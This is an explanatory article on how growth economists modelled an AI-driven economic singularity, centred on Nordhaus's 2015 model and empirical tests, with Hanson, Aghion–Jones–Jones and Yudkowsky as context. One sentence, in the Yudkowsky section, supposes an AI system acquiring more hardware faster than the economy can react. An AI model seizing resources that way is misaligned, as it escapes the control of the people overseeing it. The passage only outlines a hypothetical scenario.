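# Growth economists and the AI singularity, 2015–2021: Nordhaus, Aghion–Jones–Jones, and Trammell–Korinek

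## Growth theory and the idea of a singularity before 2015

An economic singularity is a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The idea came from mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists, who argued from the 1960s onward that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway progress. Growth economists mostly ignored it until a few of them analyzed the claim using their field's standard models between 2015 and 2021. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus (2021) worked out what the data should look like if a singularity were near. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first presented in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek then surveyed the models developed by 2020.

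Most of these economists' conclusions depend on how easily machines can replace whatever remains scarce, whether that is human labor, research talent or a particular service. Growth economists had a way to measure this long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Output, capital and factor shares

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

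Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is usually about one-third. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises it by only about 26%, because the same workers must now operate twice as many machines.

In competitive markets, an input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the owners of capital therefore receive the fraction α of national income (the capital share), and workers receive the rest (the labor share).

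Capital grows when investment exceeds depreciation. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that this process alone cannot keep output per worker growing if people save a constant fraction of their income. Each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast, so eventually all saving goes into replacement. After that, output per worker grows only if technology improves. If technology, A, grows at the rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). With g at 1.2% a year and α at one-third, that rate is 1.8% a year. It exceeds g because better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more capital.

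In 1961, Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities that a growth model should reproduce. In advanced economies, the growth rate and the shares of income going to capital and labor had been roughly stable over long periods. Economists call these the Kaldor facts, and Aghion and colleagues consider them a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century. They are awkward for the view that automation transforms growth, since automation was under way throughout that time.

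### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily buyers replace one input or good with another when relative prices change. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, buyers increase their relative use of computing by a factor of only 1.41. Because each unit costs half as much, relative spending on computing falls to about 0.71 times its old level. If σ is 1.5, relative use rises by a factor of 2.83 and relative spending by a factor of about 1.41. If σ is exactly 1, relative use doubles, which offsets the lower price and leaves spending shares unchanged, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

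To let σ take other values, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function,

Y = A·[a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is a weight on capital. The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below one. The choice of σ matters little for small changes and enormously for large ones. Take an economy where capital starts with one-third of income, hold labor and technology fixed, and multiply the capital stock by a thousand:

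| σ between capital and labor | Output multiplies by | Capital share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 64 | 83% |

With σ at 0.5, output has almost reached 1.5 times its starting level, the most that adding capital alone can achieve. Labor has become the constraint, and nearly all income goes to workers. With σ above one, output has no such limit. As capital accumulates, labor matters less and less, and output approaches a fixed multiple of the capital stock.

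That limiting case is called the AK model, in which Y = A·K and labor does not appear. Capital has no diminishing returns, so saving alone can sustain growth. If people save the fraction s of output and the fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at s·A − δ. With A at 0.4 and depreciation of 5%, growth is 5% a year indefinitely if people save 25% of output, and 9% if they save 35%. For most of the history of growth theory, this was a convenient simplification, which economists defended by counting education and skills as capital. Machines that could do everything workers do would make it literally true, because people could then build every input to production.

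### Baumol's cost disease

The same elasticity governs what happens between industries. In 1967 William Baumol described an economy with two sectors that employ only labor. Productivity rises steadily in the progressive sector but not in the stagnant one, for which his best-known example is live music. Workers can move between the sectors, so wages must rise together. In the progressive sector, higher productivity offsets the higher wage and unit costs stay flat. The stagnant sector has no such offset, so the cost of a concert rises without limit relative to the cost of a manufactured good.

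The outcome depends on demand. Baumol considered the case where people consume the two products in a fixed proportion. The progressive sector then needs fewer and fewer workers, the rest move to the stagnant sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls toward that of the stagnant sector. Suppose that 100 workers start out evenly split between the sectors, each making one unit. If productivity in manufacturing rises tenfold, output of both products rises by only about 82%. Even if it becomes infinite, output can only double, because all 100 workers would then be giving concerts.

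A task or sector that is essential but hard to improve is a bottleneck, or weak link. Baumol's fixed proportion is the extreme case, in which the elasticity of substitution between the products, σ, is zero, but bottlenecks slow growth whenever σ is below one. When σ is above one, buyers move their spending to whatever has become cheap, and the fastest-improving sector comes to dominate the economy. Aghion and colleagues cite the shrinking shares of agriculture and manufacturing in national income, which suggest that across these broad sectors the economy has historically looked more like Baumol's case.

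### Where technology comes from

In the models so far, technology improves for no stated reason. Paul Romer in 1990 made it the product of research. He wrote down an idea production function, an equation for how fast new technology arrives given the number of researchers, R, and the technology already known:

dA/dt = θ·R·A

where θ is a constant for research productivity. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of θ·R. A country that doubled its researchers would therefore double its rate of technical progress for good.

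Charles Jones, later one of the three authors of the 2017 paper on AI, objected in 1995 that the data showed no such thing. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen about fivefold since 1950, and productivity growth had not accelerated at all. He proposed a more general form,

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^φ

The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers may duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ, the research feedback, is positive if existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier, and negative if the easy discoveries come first and later ones are harder. Romer's equation is the special case where both exponents equal one.

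The growth rate of technology is now θ·R^λ/A^(1−φ). If φ is below one, every advance in A makes the next percentage point harder to get, and only a growing body of researchers can offset this. Growth is steady when numerator and denominator rise at the same pace, which gives

g = λ·n/(1−φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at one, φ at 0.5 and researchers increasing by 1% a year, technology grows at 2%. If their number stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate dwindles toward zero. More researchers put the economy at a higher level of technology; a permanently positive growth rate requires that their number go on rising, and human researchers cannot outgrow the human population forever.

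If φ is above one, even a fixed number of researchers produces accelerating growth, and the equation gives infinite technology at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The history of growth gave economists no reason to adopt such a value. But growth could still explode with φ below one if machines can do the research. The number of researchers would then depend on how many machines the economy can build, which increases each year as the economy grows.

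### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

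Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, popularized the term "singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, traced it to a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Before then, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until technological unemployment finally became real. He defined the singularity as the point beyond which existing models are useless, so his account gave economists little they could calculate.

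Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, hardware in 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Progress in chips might then level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. This is a bottleneck argument like Baumol's, applied to research.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolated exponential trends in computing and placed the singularity in 2045. A critic's blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), quotes an account by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, of questioning Kurzweil in person about one of his graphs. The graph showed a thousand-dollar computer reaching the power of one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion,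 all along the same trend line. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once machines did the designing. If Good was right, the line ought to bend upward at that point, unless each new improvement became harder at just the right rate. In Jones's equation, φ represents how the difficulty of finding improvements changes as technology advances.

### Economists on machines that replace people

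In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, expected computers to match people at every kind of work within about twenty years, but he did not expect productivity to grow much faster than before. Neither economists nor AI researchers found this combination of views natural. The sociologist Daniel Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books, reported that Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. In a letter to the same magazine, Simon (1966) wrote that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". He projected an average income of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006, which implies growth of about 3.5% a year.

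Part of the reasoning was comparative advantage, which Langlois (2002) finds in Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. People and computers think differently, so each will do the tasks it is relatively better at, even if the computer is better at all of them. This ensures that people have useful work, but not that the work pays well. Simon's technological forecast failed, so the economic half of his view was never tested.

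In 1998 the Israeli economist Joseph Zeira published a growth model in which machines take over production task by task, so automation raises both the growth rate and the capital share. That result conflicts with the Kaldor facts, and Aghion and his co-authors later began their own analysis by fixing it.

Robin Hanson went furthest. He announced a first version of his model in a post of September 1998, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and the version of 2001 contains the equations. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, began with a Cobb-Douglas function that has ordinary computers as an extra input:

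Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

M is computer capital and K is all other capital. Labor L is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, so the two are perfect substitutes. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, ordinary computers make human labor more valuable, and wages rise with output. Once computers become cheap enough, investors build machine workers for as long as the wage covers the cost, and the price of computers then sets the wage.

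Hanson chose conservative numbers: exponents of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, population growth of 1.5% a year, general technology growth of 1% a year, and computer prices that halve every two years. Before machine workers arrive, the economy grows at 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows at 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. The growth rate rises about fivefold because machines whose price falls as fast as that of computers replace a labor input that grows with the human population. It doubles again through capital accumulation, because people can now build the labor input as well. Wages halve every two years, possibly falling below subsistence. People could still grow rich from owning capital if they kept a constant fraction of it.

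In one variation in the paper, some jobs remain exclusively human because customers want a person to do them. If labor's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with output. The human jobs slow growth only slightly because the model uses a Cobb-Douglas form. Hanson describes the jobs in his economy as strong complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable, but the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one. The human jobs therefore keep a fixed share of spending however cheap everything else becomes. With an elasticity below one, that share would rise, and the remaining human jobs would hold back growth much as Baumol's concerts do.

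In the other variation, technology improves with production experience. Lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. This is hard to take as a forecast, because the parameters that reproduce ordinary growth in this version are already so close to the point where diminishing returns disappear that a very small change is enough to reach it. Hanson preferred the milder version. He did cite his own projection of historical growth trends, which gave a median date of around 2025, with large uncertainty, for a move to doubling times of one or two years, but the world economy has not made that move.

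### Yudkowsky on returns to self-improvement

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of machine self-improvement on their blogs in late 2008. Yudkowsky later tried to state the disagreement in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which separated the intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. He pointed out that Hanson's model has vast numbers of machine workers but none smarter than the best human, so it cannot address what happens when smarter machines design still smarter ones. That depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence an AI gains by applying its intelligence to improving itself.

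Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006. Because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged with a delay, the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut the reactor down. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example shows that the time each round of reinvestment takes can matter as much as the return.

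Yudkowsky described a range of possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, and self-improvement peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI systems contribute to a world economy too large for any one of them to dominate, and growth rises gradually to a much higher rate. In an "intelligence explosion", a single system improves its own software, or acquires more hardware, faster than the economy can react. Yudkowsky leaned toward the explosion. His main evidence was that human evolution had produced large gains in ability without exponentially more selection, though he conceded that this short version of the argument was heavily oversimplified.

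Yudkowsky's paper has no growth model with estimated parameters, but he called for one. He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could rule some of the curves out. When he announced the paper, he hoped economists would take up the problem, though he wanted them to study intelligence itself rather than technological acceleration in general. The economists who responded from 2015 on began with output, wages and capital, which they knew how to measure.

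### Stagnation as the leading worry

In 2015 few economists worried that growth might become too fast. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had argued since 2012 that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, had raised living standards in ways that computers could not match. American labor productivity had grown by about 2.5% a year between 1996 and 2004, when businesses adopted the internet, but only about 1.3% a year over the next eight years. After also accounting for an aging population, stalled progress in education and rising inequality, Gordon suggested that consumption growth for the bottom 99% of Americans might fall below 0.5% a year for decades.

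Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the phrase "secular stagnation" in 2013. He thought that people wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest, even at interest rates near zero, leaving too little demand to employ the economy's capacity. Like Gordon, he expected slow growth, but he attributed it to a shortage of spending rather than a shortage of good inventions. Nordhaus places such worries in a tradition that began with Malthus and has since included fears of resource depletion and of running out of great inventions.

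Growth theory was just as far from the futurists' ideas. Economists built their models and chose parameters to reproduce the steady growth that Kaldor had described. Even Hanson, who wanted to show how dramatic the effects of machine intelligence could be, assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together "to avoid super-exponential growth". Such a model can move from one steady growth rate to a higher one, but it cannot produce growth that accelerates without end, the possibility that Nordhaus took up in 2015.

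## Nordhaus's model of a growth singularity, 2015

The futurists based their case for a singularity on the falling cost of computing. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. But he argued that this trend, however long it lasts, has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth". Consumers cannot substitute information for food, and making almost anything takes labor, energy and materials as well as information.

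The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other things, which Nordhaus called "stuff". If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is above one in either consumption or production, growth will rise, perhaps extremely fast. If it is below one in both, better computers will eventually make no difference to the economy. He built one model for consumption and another for production.

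### Substitution by consumers

The consumption model is a version of Baumol's two-sector economy. The economy produces information and handicrafts from a single input, and productivity rises at the rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. Competition passes these gains on to buyers, so the price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h₁ − h₂. Buyers respond by increasing their relative use of information at σ(h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate

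σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

In Nordhaus's example, σ is 1.25 and productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. He applied the rule to computers, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods. Computers made up about 2.0% of consumer spending in 2000, and the rule predicts 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly the actual share. But one product over one decade is weak evidence, and his tests across all consumer spending mostly pointed to an elasticity below one.

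Total consumption grows at the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. When σ is below one, spending shifts toward handicrafts and the average falls, which is Baumol's cost disease. When σ is above one, spending shifts toward information and the average rises, which Nordhaus called "cost euphoria".

Cost euphoria works slowly. In the computer example, growth in total consumption rises from 1.20% to 1.26% a year over the decade, and computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Growth can approach 10% a year, the rate of progress in information, but cannot exceed it, because computers in this model are only a consumer good and owning more of them does not help anyone produce more. Nordhaus still wrote of a "demand-side Singularity" in the 2015 paper, but in his January 2017 revision he dropped that claim and stated that unbounded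 growth can come only from easy substitution in production.

### Substitution in production

For the production side, Nordhaus started from Simon's 1965 analysis of automation, which used an equation called the factor-price frontier:

w·a_L + (1 + r)·a_K = 1

Here w is the wage, r is the interest rate, and a_L and a_K are the amounts of labor and capital needed to make one unit of output, whose price is 1. An innovation reduces a_L, a_K or both, so costs fall below the price. Firms then compete for workers and capital until wages, interest rates or both rise enough to close the gap. Simon expected savers to supply capital freely, which would hold the interest rate steady. He also assumed a nearly constant capital share, and concluded that workers would receive almost all the gains. Nordhaus thought the assumption about the capital share was a mistake, because it excluded the case where machines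 readily replace labor and their owners take a growing part of income.

His own model has two inputs, labor and information capital:

Y = F(A·K, L)

K is the stock of information capital and A is its quality, which improves at a constant rate h. Ten computers that become twice as good count as twenty, so A·K measures effective capital. Technical progress augments only capital. Nordhaus folded all other inputs into L, which grows at the rate n. Saving (s) and depreciation (δ) are constant fractions, as in the AK model, and the same good serves for consumption and for new capital. Output then grows at

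g = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n

where g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock and α is the capital share, which can now change over time.

When σ is below one, effective capital becomes so plentiful relative to labor that its share of income shrinks toward zero. The first term disappears and growth falls to n. Output per worker stops rising, even though computers keep improving at the same rate.

When σ equals one, α is constant. Capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, so replacing g_K with g in the equation gives g = n + αh/(1 − α). With α at one-third and h at 10%, output per worker grows at a constant 5% a year, which is fast by historical standards.

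When σ is above one, α rises toward one and labor gradually drops out of the equation. Three steps then lead to unbounded growth:

1. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = c·A·K, where c is a constant. This is the AK model, except that A keeps improving.
2. The capital stock grows at s·Y/K − δ, which is now s·c·A − δ.
3. Output grows at the rate at which quality improves plus the rate at which capital accumulates, so g = h + s·c·A − δ.

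The middle term grows exponentially because A does. In the earlier AK example, the economy grew at a steady 5% a year when people saved 25% of output. If the quality of capital also improves by 10% a year, growth starts at 15% and reaches 25% after about seven years, 45% after fourteen and 85% after twenty-one.

Growth accelerates in this model because better computers raise output, people invest a constant fraction of that output in more computers, and each further improvement applies to a larger stock of computers. Unlike in Good's intelligence explosion, innovation itself never speeds up.

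Nordhaus's result is a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, the equations give infinite output at a finite date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus did not distinguish between the two.

### The simulation

The result surprised Nordhaus so much that he ran a simulation to check that it wasn't a mistake and wouldn't take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and capital eventually receives nearly all income. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart, and by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year.

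The wait is long because income shares move slowly when σ is only a little above one. With a CES production function, the ratio of capital income to labor income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. If σ is 1.25, the ratio grows one-fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from one-third to 80%, the ratio must rise eightfold, so effective capital per worker must increase about 33,000-fold.

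The wait also depends on capital's initial share of income. A share of one-third roughly reproduces Nordhaus's timing, but that is the share of all capital, and K in his equations is information capital alone. By Nordhaus's figures, computers and software were only about 2% of the value of American private capital in 2012. If information capital began with 2% of national income, its share would take roughly 150 years to reach one-third. In the 2017 revision, he added that slower growth in effective capital would also greatly delay the singularity.

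### Why wages rise

In the simulation, wages soar while labor's share of income collapses. "Capital eventually gets virtually all the cake," Nordhaus wrote, but total income grows so much that workers still earn more from their shrinking share. Each worker has more and more effective capital to work with. Because no machine does exactly what a worker does, additional machines make each worker's contribution more valuable.

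The CES function gives the size of this effect. When technical progress augments only capital, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. With σ at 1.25, wages therefore grow four-fifths as fast as output per worker. If labor starts with two-thirds of income, a thousandfold rise in output per worker has these effects:

| σ between capital and labor | Wage multiplies by | Labor share afterwards |
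|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 251 | 17% |
| 2 | 32 | 2% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 0.07% |

Workers gain less the more easily machines can replace them, and they gain nothing if machines are perfect substitutes. The soaring wages in the model therefore depend on the assumption that machines remain imperfect substitutes for labor.

Nordhaus explored this by dividing the workforce into skilled and unskilled workers. He assumed that information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of capital, and if income support sets the lowest wage people will accept, unskilled employment falls to zero. He compared these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, prodigies who could add several columns of figures at once and whose skill was no longer in demand once calculating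 machines arrived. Skilled workers' wages soar, as in the original simulation.

Computers could instead replace doctors and teachers while people still plug in the machines. Professionals would then move into unskilled work, leaving one kind of labor and much more equal wages. In other models, wages fall for everyone. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), for example, automation can make wages collapse to the level of the returns to capital.

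In Nordhaus's model, workers' share of national income would shrink towards zero even if they were well paid. He called this the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting a phrase John Maynard Keynes used for people who live off interest. People would still own most capital, through companies or governments, so average incomes would rise ever faster. Who received those incomes would depend on politics, taxes and inheritance.

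Nordhaus also wrote that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his equations imply that they would rise. Once capital takes nearly all income, its return is roughly output per unit of capital minus depreciation, and output per unit of capital rises by 10% a year.

### Whether information can replace materials and energy

If the elasticity is above one, the economy could in principle produce output with none of the inputs that Nordhaus folded into L, which include energy and land as well as workers. He considered the objection that this breaks the laws of physics, and replied that production needs some resources but that the amounts can shrink, potentially as fast as output grows. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer in 2015 used about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, so energy per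 operation had fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion.

The example comes from the industry where such savings have been largest. It shows that computing can economize on energy, but the model also requires that more computing can replace the energy and materials used in food, buildings and transport. If these inputs remain essential, σ is at most one for the economy as a whole, and growth does not explode.

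### Hanson's criticism

Hanson discussed the paper in a 2015 blog post titled *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that four of the model's six supply-side predictions had the wrong sign when Nordhaus compared them with American data. The two that fit implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year. Hanson added that the best estimates put the elasticity between labor and capital below one, whereas the model needs it to be above one. He still thought the paper set "a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fit the data better.

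His count of the predictions is right, but "failed" is too strong. Nordhaus derived the predictions for an economy in which easy substitution is already driving growth, and used them to check whether the United States was such an economy. The mismatch is evidence that it was not, but does not show that growth would not accelerate if information capital became a large part of the economy and could easily replace labor.

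Hanson's point about the elasticity bears more directly on the mechanism, but the evidence was less settled than he suggested. Nordhaus reviewed the published estimates in his 2017 revision. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey found that most of the evidence favored a value below one. In 2014, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing, but Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, the value Nordhaus used in his simulation. Nordhaus's own estimates for American business from 1948 to 2014 ranged from 0.66 to 1.12, depending mainly on whether he allowed for a steady trend in technology that favored one input. He concluded that the elasticity was close to one and that the data provided weak evidence at best.

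These estimates also cover all kinds of capital, while the model concerns information capital. The main study Nordhaus found on information capital, by Dewan and Min in 1997, estimated an elasticity slightly above one, but very imprecisely. He made his own estimates for information-processing equipment from changes in the prices and shares of different types of capital, and got 1.57 for 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 since 2000. These figures measure how readily firms replace other equipment and buildings with computers, so they provide little evidence about how readily firms replace workers.

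Past estimates may be a poor guide to machines that replace human intelligence altogether. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none, as with a drone, raises it without limit. His model cannot represent such a shift because it holds σ constant. Hanson's earlier model can, because its investors begin to build perfect substitutes for workers once computers are cheap enough.

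## Nordhaus's tests and what the data have shown since

Because estimates of the elasticity of substitution were inconclusive, Nordhaus looked for other signs that information was readily replacing everything else. In his 2015 paper, he proposed seven tests, one from the consumption model and six from the production model, and applied them to American data. He dated the start of the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, the capital share is about 80% at that point, so he could also project when the United States might get there.

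Five of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock were both rising, as the model requires, but so slowly that the thresholds were about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The table gives the results as of his January 2017 revision.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
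| Spending shifts toward goods that become cheaper | Spending shifted slightly toward goods that became dearer, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, threshold around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Slow decline outside computers | Negative |
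| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, threshold more than a century away |
| Wages rise ever faster | 2.6% a year in the 1990s, 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

### Consumer spending

For the demand-side test, Nordhaus took official figures on spending and prices for up to 90 categories of consumer goods and services. For each period he estimated

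Δln(spending share) = β₀ + β₁·Δln(relative price)

where Δln is the proportional change over the period. As a rough guide, σ equals 1 − β₁, so a positive β₁ means that σ is below one.

For 1929 to 2012, β₁ was 0.44, which implies an elasticity of about 0.56. When Nordhaus pooled the shorter periods, β₁ was 0.19, which implies an elasticity of 0.81. Both estimates are statistically significant and point to Baumol's cost disease. But shifts in spending slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year, because the shares of fast-improving and slow-improving industries had barely changed in two decades.

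The estimates also fell over time, from 0.90 for 1948–1969 to 0.06 for 1969–1990 and −0.17 for 1990–2013. The last estimate implies an elasticity of about 1.17, but it is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of one. The estimates may differ partly because the regressions cover different products. Only 48 categories have data going back to 1929, so the longest regression leaves out computers and internet access, the products most likely to produce cost euphoria.

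Nordhaus looked separately at six categories of information technology between 1990 and 2012. Relative prices fell in all six, but only three gained a larger share of spending. Information equipment became 21% cheaper each year and its share grew 4.7% a year, while video equipment became 11% cheaper each year and its share shrank. Consumers evidently respond very differently to falling prices for different technologies, so a single estimate for all of them is of little use in predicting how they would respond to a new one.

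### Productivity, wages and the capital stock

Total factor productivity is output per unit of capital and labor combined, so its growth excludes gains from using more machines or workers. In the United States, its growth rate rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been low since 1970. Nordhaus found no sign of acceleration in the data to 2014.

The wage test was also negative, but it adds little to the evidence from productivity and labor's share of income. If wages are measured in units of output, their growth rate equals the growth of output per hour plus the growth of labor's share. Slow productivity growth and a falling labor share therefore guarantee slow wage growth.

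The test of the capital–output ratio has a different problem. Nordhaus expected the ratio of effective capital to output to rise ever faster as the singularity approached, but his equations imply that it would rise ever more slowly. Effective capital grows at h + g_K, and once capital takes nearly all income, output grows at the same rate. With the parameters of his simulation, the ratio rises by about 10% a year when capital receives one-third of income, by about 6% when it receives 80%, and hardly at all after that. The sensible test is therefore whether the ratio is rising, rather than whether its growth is accelerating.

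By that standard, the result for capital as a whole is still negative. The ratio fell by 0.5% a year between 1960 and 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2012. It rose for information capital, and for computers it rose by 21% a year in the 1990s and 6% a year from 2000 to 2012. Those figures look much like what the model predicts, but computers were too small a share of the capital stock to affect the total.

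Nordhaus briefly applied the same reasoning to the armed forces, where the incentive to replace people with machines is especially strong. The share of American defense spending that went to pay had risen slightly over the previous two decades, whereas widespread automation would have lowered it.

One commenter in an online forum discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarized the tests as showing that productivity was not accelerating and that the trends in capital and information technology were compatible with a singularity only after a century or more. Based on this kind of economic evidence alone, the commenter would probably have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%.

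### The two projections

Capital's share of American income was about 40% in 2015. Nordhaus projected that it would rise by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend he estimated for the period after 2000. At that rate, it would take 85 years to rise another 40 points and would cross the 80% threshold in 2100. He gave a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to estimate the trend.

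That margin is probably too narrow. The regression also includes a trend for the whole period since 1948, and 0.47 is the change in that trend after 2000. Adding the two gives 0.45 points a year for the whole economy, which makes little difference. For the nonfarm business sector, which Nordhaus considered better measured, the sum is only 0.32 points a year. At that rate, capital's share of the sector would take until about 2140 to rise from 40% to 80%.

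It is also unclear how much computers contributed to the rise in capital's share of income. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. The figures for the whole economy also include the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Some economists attributed much of the increase to housing or to measurement error, so Nordhaus treated his estimates as an upper bound. He wanted more research before anyone linked the trend to information technology.

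Information capital consists of information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research. Its share of the value of private capital rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012, growing about 1.5% a year. Nordhaus extrapolated that growth rate instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points each year. At that rate, the share would reach 80% in about 2150.

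This projection uses the simulation's 80% threshold, which is for capital's share of income, but its data measure information capital's share of the capital stock. The difference matters because computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a dollar invested in them has to earn much more per year than a dollar invested in a building. If each dollar of computers and software earned 40 cents a year and each dollar of other capital earned 8 cents, computers and software would have earned almost 10% of all capital income in 2012, when they made up 2.1% of the capital stock.

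### How the tests would perform in Nordhaus's own model

A simple way to judge a forecasting method is to try it on an economy whose future is known. Take the parameters of Nordhaus's simulation. Let capital begin with one-third of income, let output and the capital stock both begin by growing at 5% a year, and set depreciation at 5%. An economist living in this economy watches it for ten years and then draws straight lines:

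| | Start | Year 10 | Year the straight line reaches the threshold | Year the model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (threshold 80%) | 33% | 40% | 66 | 53 |
| Growth rate (threshold 20%) | 5.0% | 6.2% | 121 | 48 |

The projection based on capital's share is 13 years late, which is tolerable. The projection based on growth is more than 70 years late, because most of the acceleration comes at the end. Nordhaus was right to use factor shares for his dates, and extrapolating them in a straight line is less misleading than the shape of his growth chart might suggest.

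The productivity test works less well if information capital starts out small. If its share of income starts at 2%, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The share takes about 35 years to double, and information capital then adds 0.4 points. No one could detect that change, because productivity data vary far more from one decade to the next. Even after a century, the addition is under two points. A flat productivity trend is therefore good evidence against a singularity within a few decades by this route, but almost no evidence about whether one will eventually happen.

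All of this assumes that σ stays the same. In Hanson's model, growth and income shares are steady until machine workers become cheap enough to build, and then growth jumps about tenfold. Before the jump, an economist testing for acceleration and for shifts in income shares would find neither.

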